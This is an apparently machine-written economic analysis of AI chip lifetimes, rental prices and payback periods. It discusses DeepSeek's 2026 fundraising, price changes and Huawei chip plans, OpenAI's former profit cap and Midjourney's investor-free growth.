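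A chip can therefore reach the end of its economic life while it still works perfectly. The ten-kilowatt server from the earlier example uses 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is 10 cents of electricity an hour. Suppose that cooling, space, repairs and staff bring the total running cost to 25 cents an hour. The owner should keep the chip on if it rents for 50 cents an hour, whatever its value in the accounts, and switch it off if it rents for only 20 cents.

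If a data centre has run out of electricity or space, its owner may remove an old chip that still covers its running costs, because a new one could earn more in its place.

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) uses similar distinctions to criticise both sides. An old chip that still works does not show that its owner spread the cost correctly or that buying it was a good investment. Replacing chips quickly also does not prove that the old ones lost their value.

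### What old chips rented for in 2026

Rental prices are the best public evidence of a chip's economic life, because a customer who pays for an old chip must find it useful. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the hourly rates at Massed Compute, a chip rental company, on 8 October 2026 as $1.35 for an A100, $2.73 for its successor, the H100, and $3.62 for the H200, an H100 with more memory. The A100, a six-year-old design, was listed at about half the price of the H100 and more than five times the 25-cent running cost assumed above.

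A list price may not be what customers actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares advertised H100 prices with an index of actual transactions in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, and the transaction price was $2.74, about 22% lower. Massed Compute's H100 rate was almost exactly the transaction price, which makes its other rates more believable.

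Newer chips rent for much more than the H100. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. These "implied" prices are not directly comparable with the H100 index, so the exact ratio between generations is uncertain.

On this evidence, the chips that companies bought early in the decade last longer than two to three years. But AI capacity was in short supply in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were "gobbling" up AI capacity almost as fast as the company could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). When new chips are hard to get, some customers rent old ones instead, which raises the rents on them.

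There are signs that this happened. Massed Compute raised the price of the L40S, another older chip, from 88 to 97 cents an hour in September, and H100 and H200 prices rose again in the last week of November. DeepSeek's March 2025 calculation assumed a rent of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that this generation of chips cost at least as much to rent in late 2026 as it had a year and a half earlier, even though equipment normally gets cheaper as it ages.

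If supply catches up, customers will be able to choose between chips, and those that produce the fewest tokens per unit of electricity will probably lose customers first. Rents in 2026 are therefore good evidence that an A100 could have an economic life of six years, but weaker evidence that a B200 will. Companies are also installing new chips in far greater numbers than they installed A100s, so owners will be trying to rent out many more old chips in 2031.

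Burry could be too pessimistic about how long chips last and still be partly right about the accounts. Most large buyers depreciate their chips by the same amount every year. If a chip earns much more in its first two years than in its last two, this makes the early years look too profitable. Cooper accepts that depreciation in the early years may well be too low, though he blames the accounting rules. American rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, so a part that ages quickly can be depreciated over the longer life used for the rest.

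### From years to cents per hour

Bryant (2025), in *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry’s Fears*, puts the price of Nvidia's leading chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. The illustrative $300,000 server with eight chips fits that description, at $37,500 a chip including its share of the rest of the machine. Dividing $37,500 by the hours of paid work gives the hardware cost of an hour:

| Economic life | Cost per paid hour, always busy | Cost per paid hour, busy half the time | Gross margin with a ten-month payback |
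|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $2.14 | $4.28 | 58% |
| Three years | $1.43 | $2.85 | 72% |
| Five years | $0.86 | $1.71 | 83% |
| Six years | $0.71 | $1.43 | 86% |

Utilisation matters as much as lifetime. A chip that is in use half the time for six years costs the same per paid hour as one that is in use all the time for three. Owners have much more control over utilisation than over lifetime, because they can look for customers at night or fill idle hours with research, but they can't stop Nvidia from releasing a better chip.

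The margins in the last column assume that the server recovers its cost in ten months and keeps earning at the same rate. They are lower for shorter server lives, but even over two years the owner takes in 2.4 times the server's price. At that rate, the owner loses money on the hardware only if the server becomes useless within ten months.

DeepSeek charged 87 cents for V4-Pro, of which an estimated 15 cents covered direct costs. If those 15 cents all went to hardware with a five-year life, a three-year life would raise the cost to 25 cents and a two-year life to 37 cents. DeepSeek could therefore badly overestimate how long its servers last and still cover its direct costs.

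A company that prices for a slow payback has no such protection. Suppose it charges only enough to recover the cost of a server in 36 months. Its gross margin is 50% if the server lasts six years, but it only breaks even if the server lasts three. If Burry's lower figure of two years is right, it recovers only two-thirds of the server's cost. The two companies might charge the same price per token, since efficient software lets a company sell more tokens from each server.

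Companies that rent out chips are closer to this second position. At the October price of $2.74, an H100 that cost $37,500 and is always rented earns $2.49 an hour after running costs and pays for itself in about 21 months. If the chip is rented half the time and costs as much to run when idle, paying it off takes 46 months. This is why CoreWeave wants customers to sign four-year contracts. Owners who bought their chips for less would break even sooner.

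A server's revenue is also unlikely to stay level for years and then stop. If a server brings in $30,000 a month in its first year, and its revenue halves every year after that because newer chips push prices down, it brings in $360,000 in the first year, $180,000 in the second, $90,000 in the third, and about $698,000 over five years. The gross margin is 57%, almost the same as if the server had brought in $30,000 a month for two years and then failed. The server would have lasted five years, but nearly 80% of its revenue would have come in the first two.

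DeepSeek can slow that decline by improving its software so that each server produces more tokens as the price per token falls. Its competitors can do the same, though, and Chinese developers' recent price cuts show how fast token prices can change. Early revenue is safer than revenue that depends on prices four years from now, and a ten-month payback depends very little on revenue from later years.

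### Debt, paid-off chips and the race

Suppose a company borrows the $300,000 at 10% interest and repays it over four years. It owes about $7,600 a month, or $1.30 an hour per chip. With running costs of 25 cents an hour, the company has to earn $1.55 an hour from each chip, around the clock, to break even. If the rent falls to $1, the company should keep the chip on because the rent still exceeds the running costs, but it will be 55 cents short of its loan payment every hour. A company with the same chip and no debt would make 75 cents an hour at the same rent.

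A company that borrowed to buy its chips still owes the instalments if it switches the chips off, so it needs customers who will pay more for each hour of chip time. One way to get them is to offer a better model. Developers can charge many times as much for a strong new model as for a weaker one, and Anthropic already gets most of its revenue from its newest models. Chip debt can therefore push a developer to release its next model sooner.

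The amounts are large enough to affect decisions about safety. A developer that owes $1.30 an hour on each of 100,000 chips pays about $175 million in instalments during eight weeks of safety tests. The delay costs much less than that, because the chips can serve the previous model in the meantime. But the payments continue throughout, and if the previous model is losing customers, managers will feel financial pressure every week. A shorter economic life adds to the pressure, because the same eight weeks are a larger share of the time in which the chips can earn good money.

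This pressure is greater for some companies than for others. Alphabet raised about $85 billion of debt in a year, according to Wallstreetcn, and Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026. But both have other large businesses that can cover a mistake. Microsoft made a net profit of $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026 and could survive a much shorter server life than it assumes, though this would hurt its shareholders.

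A cloud company also does not need a leading model of its own, because it can rent chips to whichever developer has one. A four-year lease passes much of the risk to that developer, which has to pay every month whether or not its model is still competitive. Long-term leases and purchase commitments of the kind Anthropic has signed therefore work much like debt, and can put a developer under the same pressure even if it has not borrowed any money.

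A company whose chips have already paid for themselves, however, can undercut anyone who is still paying for their hardware. A small company with 100 servers, or 800 chips, and no loans might sell chip time, in the form of tokens from an open-weight model, for $1 per chip-hour. If its chips are busy half the time, revenue is about $3.5 million a year and running costs are $1.75 million, which leaves $1.75 million for a small staff. The company does not have to grow, satisfy investors or train a stronger model.

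The company cannot do this forever, because replacing its 100 servers would cost $30 million, or 17 years of that surplus even before paying staff. Rajgopal borrows the investor Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the money a business must spend to maintain its current position, and warns that this can exceed depreciation. The small company's low price leaves out most of this spending. Unless it raises its price or fills its idle hours, it is subsidizing its customers by using up servers it cannot afford to replace.

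Newer chips may make old ones unprofitable to run before they wear out. Suppose an old chip costs 25 cents an hour to run and produces a million tokens an hour, so its running cost is 25 cents per million tokens. A new chip bought for $37,500 and used constantly for five years costs $1.11 an hour, including the same hourly running cost. If it produces five million tokens an hour, its full cost is 22 cents per million. Its owner can then charge less than the old chip's running cost and still recover the purchase price. In this example, that becomes possible once the new chip is more than about 4.4 times as productive as the old one.

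Better software for old chips postpones that moment if the new chips don't gain as much from it. Idle time on the new chips can postpone it too. Ornn Compute quotes the argument that a fully used A100 can do a job more cheaply than an expensive, underused B200. A shortage helps even more, because it keeps prices above the full cost of new chips, and the owners of old ones can charge nearly as much for the same tokens. The small company is safest while others are short of computing power, and its position gets worse once the large developers have bought all the new chips they want.

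A company that earns back the cost of its chips in ten months is in a stronger position than either the borrower or the owner of ageing chips. It can repay a loan before the next generation of chips arrives in quantity, and use later revenue to buy replacements. Paying for chips therefore gives it little reason to rush out a new model. It could stay small for years, or spend the surplus on more chips and a larger model.

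## DeepSeek's funding, prices and data centres since June 2026

Liang wanted DeepSeek to grow much faster than its earnings allowed. Zhang Yaqi reports that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Its revenue in those seven months was 475 million yuan. Between June and October it raised more than 150 billion yuan, and in August it more than doubled its prices.

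### Why Liang took outside money

In 2024, Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money soon. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) traces his change of mind to the spring of 2026, when researchers were leaving. The technical report on V4, published in late April, lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent. Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, reportedly joined ByteDance.

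DeepSeek had given its staff share options, but nobody knew what they were worth until outsiders first bought shares in a funding round in June. At the price those investors paid, a new pool of employee options equal to 5% of the company was worth about 17.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September, according to Zhitong Finance (智通财经), so an even split would have given each person options worth nearly 60 million yuan, or about $8.7 million.

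Liang also wanted DeepSeek to build and run its own data centres, which his hedge fund could not easily pay for alone. But the loss of researchers seems to have been the deciding reason for seeking outside funding. Although DeepSeek had no lenders or outside shareholders pressing it to grow, its rivals put it under that pressure by bidding for its researchers.

### Two rounds in five months

DeepSeek's first funding round closed on 16 June, raising about 51 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put in around 20 billion of this himself. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

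The terms were unusually good for Liang. Most outside investors had to buy in through a partnership that he manages, and they agreed not to sell for five years. Only a state AI fund, with a 0.28% stake, got direct voting shares. Liang kept more than 75% of the company. He could ask for these terms because so many people wanted to invest. Huxiu describes one investor who paid a go-between 5 million yuan for an introduction, made three trips to Hangzhou without meeting Liang, and eventually got the money back.

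DeepSeek was raising money again within weeks. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, reports that the company was seeking at least 10 billion yuan in July. It suspended the talks at the end of the month after the transcript of Liang's investor call leaked, then quietly resumed them in August with a target of 50 billion yuan. The round closed on 22 October at about 100 billion yuan.

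According to November company registration records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which is now valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside contributors, and the state-controlled operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined them. The records do not include the amount raised, though earlier reports put the final figure at 105.5 billion yuan. If Liang bought none of the new shares, a 75% stake would have shrunk to about 62%, still enough for control.

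DeepSeek reportedly plans to list on the stock market next. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek had chosen a bank for a listing on Shanghai's technology board. DeepSeek also hired a former venture investor as finance chief in September. In late October, TechNode cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company might list early in 2027. As of 2 December, no DeepSeek headline on the financial site Anue (鉅亨網) reported a listing application.

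A rule that the Shanghai exchange published on 17 June, the day after the first round closed, allows DeepSeek to list while losing money. DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) explains that developers of large models can now qualify without profits or large revenue if they have a model in wide use, a place in the main model rankings, and the ability to keep developing new versions. A company that has stopped trying to improve its models would therefore struggle to list this way, even if its API sold well.

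If DeepSeek applies to list by the end of 2026, exchange rules will stop the second-round investors from selling before 2029, and those who invested through the first-round partnership must wait until 2031. These delays protect Liang from shareholders who want a quick return, but they do less to relieve the pressure to grow. The valuation was about 92 times DeepSeek's annual rate of revenue in September, so investors must expect the company to get bigger.

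### Who pays for the research

DeepSeek's gross profit for January to July was about 212 million yuan, enough to cover only 2% of what it spent on infrastructure. Most of the rest must have come from Liang, his hedge fund and, after June, the new shareholders.

DeepSeek's net loss of 715 million yuan for the period is a poor guide to what its research costs, because most of the 11 billion yuan it spent had not yet been recorded as an expense. Revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million imply total costs of about 1.2 billion. The remaining spending, close to 10 billion yuan, presumably went on equipment or on rent paid in advance. If all of it bought equipment with a five-year life, it would add about 2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs.

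Sales have since grown quickly. Huxiu puts revenue in September at an annual rate of about $1 billion. Liang had told investors that this amount would cover research and everything else, but by then he was planning to spend far more.

### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek plans a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a power supply of about a gigawatt and at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for each chip in September, so the chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan ($6 billion), or about six years of DeepSeek's revenue at that month's rate. The power supply would leave room for expansion, because 160,000 chips would need only a fifth of a gigawatt if each chip and its share of the server draws 1.25 kilowatts, as in the earlier example.

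Huawei cannot yet supply nearly that many chips. Its first allocation to DeepSeek was about 16,000, while the big Chinese internet companies got well over 100,000. At the September price, 16,000 chips cost about 4 billion yuan, or 8% of the first funding round, so DeepSeek had more money than it could yet spend on Huawei chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory had raised that price by 20% to 50% in two months.

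The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Liang reckoned that four Huawei chips did the work of one from Nvidia, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that it takes three to five to match a B300 at inference. On that estimate, DeepSeek's allocation was equivalent to between 3,200 and 5,300 B300s.

On 1 December DeepSeek published its own figures. Zhao Yunfan (赵云帆, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that a 950DT running V4.1 Flash brings in 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for a competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The ratio of 2.7 to one is somewhat better than Liang's estimate.

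So far DeepSeek has used the Ascend chips to run models. Training models is harder, and in September DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia for it. The United States does not allow Nvidia's best chips to be sold to China. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told the investors that his larger competitors needed Huawei more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Anue reports that in November the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found patterns in the published parameters of six Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, that match Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

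Huxiu reports that Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek may begin training on Huawei's 950DT chip around the end of the year. It also reports that Huawei plans to reserve for DeepSeek most of the first batch of its next chip, the 960DT, due in early 2027. If that happens, DeepSeek will finally be able to use its money to train a much larger model. One analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects the leading Chinese models to grow from about 2 trillion parameters to between 5 and 8 trillion within a year.

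### The August price rise

On 13 August DeepSeek announced that it would raise its prices on 16 August. The company said this was "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The table shows the price of a million output tokens at each stage. The April prices come from Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*, and the date of the May cut comes from karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*.

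| In force from | Smaller model | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| April launch | $0.28 (V4-Flash) | $3.48 |
| 22 May | $0.28 (V4-Flash) | $0.87 |
| 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 (V4-Flash) | $1.98 |
| 16 August, peak | $1.32 (V4-Flash) | $3.96 |
| September, off-peak | $0.60 (V4.1 Flash) | $1.98 |
| September, peak | $1.20 (V4.1 Flash) | $3.96 |

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak time as seven hours on each working day, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer who sent requests evenly through the week would have paid an average of about $2.39 for V4-Pro and $0.80 for V4-Flash, roughly 2.8 times the July price of each. Most headlines gave the peak price, which was more than four times the July price. A Chinese office that used the models only in working hours would have paid that full increase, while American offices are mostly closed during peak time.

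The August change largely undid the May price cut for V4-Pro, though the new average price was still 31% below the launch price. The discount, described as permanent, had lasted 86 days. V4-Flash had never been discounted, and many developers had chosen it because it was so cheap.

The price of cached text rose by more. DeepSeek had charged 0.025 yuan per million cached tokens on V4-Pro since May. It now charges 0.15 yuan off-peak and 0.30 yuan at peak, six and twelve times as much. The amounts are tiny, but they add up for AI agents, which constantly reuse cached text.

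DeepSeek cut prices again in September. It launched V4.1 Flash on the 10th, telling customers that the model was cheaper to run and that the company was "passing the savings on" to them. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists new input at $0.15 per million tokens off-peak, down 32% from V4-Flash, and cached input at $0.003, down 57%. The price of output fell by only 9%.

Whether customers were better off than in July depends on which model they had been using. DeepSeek reported that V4.1 Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 62.7% for V4-Pro. A programmer who had paid $0.87 for V4-Pro could switch to a stronger coding model and pay about $0.73 on average. V4-Flash users also got a better model, but paid about 2.6 times as much per output token as in July.

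DeepSeek had planned to shut down V4-Pro and move its customers to V4.1 Flash at the lower price, but before the deadline it decided to keep V4-Pro at the August rates. V4-Pro was still better at questions that test broad knowledge, so some customers had a reason to keep using it.

Song Sihang (宋思杭, 2026) reports in *压力给到梁文锋一边了* that in mid-November DeepSeek began charging developers separately for web search, document scanning and speech. Around the same time, according to TMTPost, the company limited free users to about 40,000 characters per message and made heavy users wait for their allowance to refill. The app shows what each conversation would cost but still does not charge for it. Song also finds that DeepSeek is no longer clearly the cheapest in China, since Zhipu's comparable model costs less.

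### Do the new prices still fit ten months?

DeepSeek has not published a payback period for its new prices, so it has to be inferred. Two rough calculations both give a figure well below ten months.

If DeepSeek's prices in May recovered the cost of a server in ten months, as Liang told the investors, the August prices, 2.8 times as high for the same work, would recover it in about three and a half. A 20% to 50% increase in hardware prices would lengthen that to between 4.3 and 5.4 months. Recovery would still take ten months only if equipment costs had risen by 180% or the servers spent far more time idle, which is unlikely at a company that was short of chips.

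The other uses the December figures, which reflect the September prices. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a 250,000-yuan chip pays for itself in 2,120 hours, or just under three months. The chip also needs a server, a network and a building, and if these add 50% to the cost, it takes 4.4 months.

That second result is probably too optimistic. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calculated the revenue from its API prices, so the total may include tokens that free users received. Huxiu's *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026) notes that DeepSeek also measured for just two hours, with one model, and assumed that the chips were 80% busy. However, it used off-peak prices although the two hours fell in peak time. Even so, with the server and building included, a ten-month payback needs only 51 yuan an hour, so DeepSeek could earn less than half of its published figure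 and still meet the old target.

DeepSeek has therefore probably stopped pricing by the ten-month rule, at least for now. A chip shortage explains the August price rise better than a change in the company's attitude to profit. A company with more requests than its chips can handle can make customers queue, turn some away, or raise the price until some leave or move their work to the night. DeepSeek's stated reason and its half-price off-peak rate both fit the third option. Liang had already admitted to setting one high price because he feared too much demand.

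The increase also gives some support to his claim that customers would hardly notice a doubling. Zhang Yaqi cites a report that DeepSeek's revenue was running at $400 million to $500 million a year in July. By September, after the price rise, the rate was about $1 billion. Higher prices alone could explain that growth, even if use had not increased. But DeepSeek also released a popular new model that month and the whole market was growing, so the effect of the price rise cannot be isolated.

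Liang had warned, though, that high prices would let other companies sell his models at a profit. Yotta Labs, which runs such a service, charged $0.99 for V4-Flash output and $2.97 for V4-Pro in October, 25% below DeepSeek's August peak prices. Both prices were above DeepSeek's off-peak prices, so customers saved money with Yotta only during Beijing office hours. If DeepSeek raised its prices much further, it would start losing customers at other times too.

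### What Liang wants the money for

DeepSeek has not confirmed the leaked transcript. In the extracts translated by Momentum Works, Liang said that the first purpose of each new model was to be useful to DeepSeek itself, so that the company could build the next one faster. He considered this the quickest route to artificial general intelligence. He said the model did not yet work on its own but was already very useful alongside people. Anthropic's prospectus describes much the same plan under the name "closing the loop".

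Liang expected progress to be gradual at first, then to speed up as AI took over more of the research. He saw no ceiling to what larger language models could do, in China or in America. If he is right, DeepSeek's main limit is computing power, and more chips would bring it closer to its goal. He mentioned one other bottleneck, high-quality data labelled by people. Half of his core researchers were working on it, and he thought it would take about a year however much he spent.

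ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of such systems never came up in four hours. This is weak evidence about what Liang believes, because the investors chose most of the subjects and asked most about training on Chinese chips. A founder raising money also has little reason to bring up the ways his product could go wrong. Still, he spoke at length about AI that helps build its own successor, the development safety researchers most want to slow down, and he apparently mentioned no test or condition that would make DeepSeek wait.

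Liang did not sound hurried. DeepSeek's researchers seldom work overtime and spend at least half their hours on projects they choose themselves. He defended this free time as the best way to get new ideas. ChinaTalk suggests that a company in second place naturally hopes the race will be long, but DeepSeek's relaxed schedule is also compatible with a very ambitious plan.

### A means to capability, or a limit giving way

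One interpretation of the past six months is that Liang never meant to limit DeepSeek's growth. He gave up profit he did not need for things he wanted more, such as researchers who liked the mission and developers who built on his models. When he needed computing power, he raised money for it and charged more. On this reading, DeepSeek needs more money than before, but his approach has not changed.

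Others think DeepSeek is abandoning its principles. It had refused outside money but now has dozens of investors. Liang told the first of them that he had not founded the company to list it, but it may be listed within a year. Song says that DeepSeek has turned towards commercial services since the fundraising began, and that it has slipped in the capability rankings. R1 ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2025, while V4.1 Flash ranked fourteenth in October 2026.

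The ranking is not as bad for DeepSeek as it looks, because V4.1 Flash is the smaller of its two lines and the index has changed since 2025. By mid-November DeepSeek had gone nearly seven months without a new flagship, while Anthropic and OpenAI had each released several models. Only 16,000 of a planned 160,000 Ascend chips had been delivered, so a lack of hardware is a more likely reason for the delay than a loss of interest in research.

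The order of events also supports the first reading. DeepSeek was already spending 23 times its revenue on infrastructure before it raised prices, and most of that spending must have been under way or planned while V4-Pro was at its cheapest. The September price cut is hard to explain if investors had forced Liang to maximise profit, and he gave them very little power to do so.

In May, Liang could still fall back on API sales if progress stalled. The second reading is right that this would now be a disaster for the shareholders, because he and other investors have put 156 billion yuan into the company at a valuation that assumes enormous growth. DeepSeek is still under less financial pressure than a developer with debts or large purchase commitments, but to train stronger models it has moved a long way towards the growth-financed business model.

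### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI made a more formal promise to limit profits in March 2019, when it was a nonprofit that needed money for computing. It set up a company that outsiders could invest in and capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Later investors would have lower caps, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

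The cap determined who would get OpenAI's profits if they became enormous. It did not limit OpenAI's prices, its spending or the power of its models. It probably helped OpenAI raise money, because it reassured people who distrusted an ordinary company. OpenAI was still losing money when it dropped the cap, so the cap never diverted any profit to the nonprofit.

OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns for much the same reason it had introduced it. The company needed more capital, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank reserved the right to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the cap had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong competitors. In October 2025 the investors exchanged their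 capped interests for ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company.

Competition was thus part of the case for removing the limit, although such a limit is most useful to the public when developers are racing each other. Competition had the same effect at DeepSeek, where rivals' job offers helped end the company's refusal of outside money. Both companies limited profit until doing so made it harder to pay for stronger models.

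OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could act, and they obtained conditions, including a safety committee with the power to stop a release. But DeepSeek needed nobody's permission to raise its prices. It warned customers of an increase about ten days ahead and told them the new rates three days before they applied.

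## Midjourney, a developer without outside investors

Midjourney, a San Francisco company that makes an image generator, has turned down outside investment since David Holz founded it in 2021. DeepSeek did the same until June 2026. Midjourney trains its own models and pays for them mostly with subscription revenue. It does not publish financial statements, so public information about its finances comes from Holz, journalists, and firms that estimate private companies' sales.

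### Profitable from the first summer

Midjourney opened to the public in July 2022. Within weeks, Holz told interviewers that it was already profitable, with about ten employees and no investors, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO* (2022). The Information's *'He Doesn't Need VC in His Life'* (2023) put revenue at over $200 million with 40 employees, and The Information's *Midjourney Is Profitable and Chasing Hardware Dreams* reported that the company was still profitable in March 2026. No auditor has publicly confirmed these financial claims, but the company's profitability is easy to believe because it could not have sustained large losses for four years without raising money.

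The revenue figures are less certain. Midjourney reportedly made $300 million in revenue in 2024, according to Pillay (2025) in TIME. The usual figure for 2025 is $500 million, which Latka, a site that collects data on private companies, marks as an estimate. Sacra, a research firm, still lists more than $200 million, but it also estimates that about 1.4 million subscribers pay roughly $30 a month, which would come to about $504 million a year.

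| Year | Revenue | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million (press report) | About 10 in August | $5 million |
| 2023 | Over $200 million (press report) | 40 | Over $5 million |
| 2024 | $300 million (press report) | No reliable figure | |
| 2025 | $500 million (estimate) | 107 (estimate) | $4.7 million |

The staff numbers are just as unreliable. Latka lists 60 Midjourney employees in April 2026, down from 107 a year earlier, which would raise revenue per employee to $8.3 million if sales did not fall. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives 131 in January. A month later, AI Magazine printed both 173 and "fewer than 50" in the same short entry. The apparent fall to 60 may therefore come from different ways of counting. Latka also lists 100,000 customers and revenue of $200 million, or $2,000 per customer, although Midjourney's most expensive plan costs $1,440 a year.

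Midjourney's revenue per employee is $2.9 million even using the figures that give the lowest result, $500 million in revenue and 173 people. DeepSeek, with about 300 staff, reached $3.3 million per employee at September's rate of sales. Runway, which makes video models, has raised $859.5 million and has 382 employees and revenue of $28 million, by Latka's count. That is about $73,000 per employee, though the revenue figure may be old.

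### Subscribers as a source of capital

Midjourney charges $10, $30, $60 or $120 a month, depending mainly on how much computing time the customer wants. The two cheapest plans cost the same as they did in August 2022, when The Verge interviewed Holz for *An engine for the imagination*. Midjourney may have kept those prices steady for four years because of competition rather than restraint. ChatGPT, whose most common subscription costs $20 a month, has included OpenAI's newer image generator since March 2025, so Midjourney might lose customers if it charged more.

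Midjourney gave new users 25 free credits in 2022, but Sacra now describes the service as subscription-only. This saves a great deal of money because Midjourney, unlike DeepSeek, has not had to support a large free service in the hope that its users will eventually be valuable.

In its early days, Midjourney rented most of its computing. Holz told The Verge that each image was made on a $20,000 server, which the company rented by the minute. The Decoder reports that Midjourney was using about 10,000 of these servers. Buying that many would have cost $200 million, four times its 2022 revenue. Renting also left the cloud companies with the risk that the chips would become outdated or sit idle.

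In October 2023 Holz told users that when people paid by the month, Midjourney had to rent computing power from cloud companies by the month, at a premium and sometimes with less stability. Yearly subscriptions, paid in advance, solved this problem. CEOInterviews' *David Holz on infrastructure investment* quotes him as saying the company was taking all the yearly subscriptions and "dumping it into servers". He expected to have four times as much computing power by the end of the year, according to CEOInterviews' *David Holz on cloud infrastructure*. Midjourney also owned some hardware. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Holz had started buying graphics cards in bulk in 2021 because he expected a shortage.

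Yearly subscriptions work like an interest-free loan from customers. If 100,000 people each pay $300 in January, the company immediately has $30 million, enough for 100 of the $300,000 servers used in earlier examples, and provides the images over the following 12 months. If customers don't renew, the company has less to spend the next year but owes them nothing. Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, last far longer than its customers' do.

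### How much training the revenue can buy

Holz would not tell The Verge what Midjourney's own models cost, but he said that training an image model cost about $50,000 a try and that a developer needed three to 20 tries. At that rate, a model would cost $150,000 to $1 million, or 0.3% to 2% of Midjourney's 2022 revenue.

Later models surely cost more. Midjourney spent nine months training version 6 from scratch, and nobody has published the cost. But the company can also afford more. If it took in $500 million in 2025 and spent $200 million on serving customers and $100 million on staff and everything else, it would have $200 million left, or 40% of revenue, for training, experiments and savings. A single $50 million training run would take 10% of revenue and cost 50 times the top of Holz's 2022 range. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, that would pay for about 6,200 H100 chips for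 four months.

The cost split is invented, since Midjourney's real one is private. But under a fairly wide range of assumptions, an image developer with sales on this scale can still train a new model every year without outside funding.

### Why Holz turned investors away

Holz had already run a venture-backed company, Leap Motion, which made sensors that track hand movements. He spent about 12 years there. The company raised over $100 million and eventually sold for about a tenth of its peak valuation, according to Contrary Research. Holz told The Verge that he left because he wanted something other than "a big venture-backed company". He said nobody at Midjourney was pressing him to sell something or go public, and he wanted a home where he could work on interesting projects for the next ten years.

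By May 2026 Holz had a more commercial argument. He said at a science fair that he had spent his own money until he was $1,000 in debt, which made him very keen to earn some. He said founders who raise money can lose that motivation and start working towards the next funding round. He added that attracting investors is not the same as making something customers will buy (CEOInterviews, *David Holz on venture capital*).

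Investors confirm that Midjourney chose to go without outside funding. The Information's 2023 profile describes venture capitalists sending Holz unsolicited offers. One of them, Mike Volpi of Index Ventures, had dinner with him and learned that he did not intend to raise money. Refusing was easy by then, because Midjourney was already profitable and Holz would have had to give up part of the company for money he did not need.

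Holz also has a different goal from the founders of the large AI companies. *Lessons from David Holz*, a collection of his remarks, quotes him telling PC Gamer in 2022 that "we're not trying to build God". He said Midjourney wanted to amplify people's imagination. A company with that aim can be satisfied with a good image generator and doesn't need the ever-growing number of chips required to pursue artificial general intelligence.

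### Did independence slow the releases?

If investors were the main reason developers hurry, Midjourney should be in less of a hurry than others. Its major versions have in fact come further apart:

| Version | First release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | April 2022 | 2 |
| V3 | July 2022 | 3 |
| V4 | November 2022 | 3 |
| V5 | March 2023 | 4 |
| V6 | December 2023 | 9 |
| V7 | April 2025 | 15 |
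| V8 | March 2026 | 11 |

Midjourney did not choose all of this delay. Holz first said version 8 might arrive at the end of 2025, then moved the date to January, then February, then early March. On 11 March 2026, users questioned him about it in his weekly session on Discord, the chat service where Midjourney began. "However stressed you are waiting, we're probably more stressed doing the actual work," he told them, as The Information reports. An early version came out six days later. Holz was plainly trying to release it sooner, under pressure from subscribers who could cancel.

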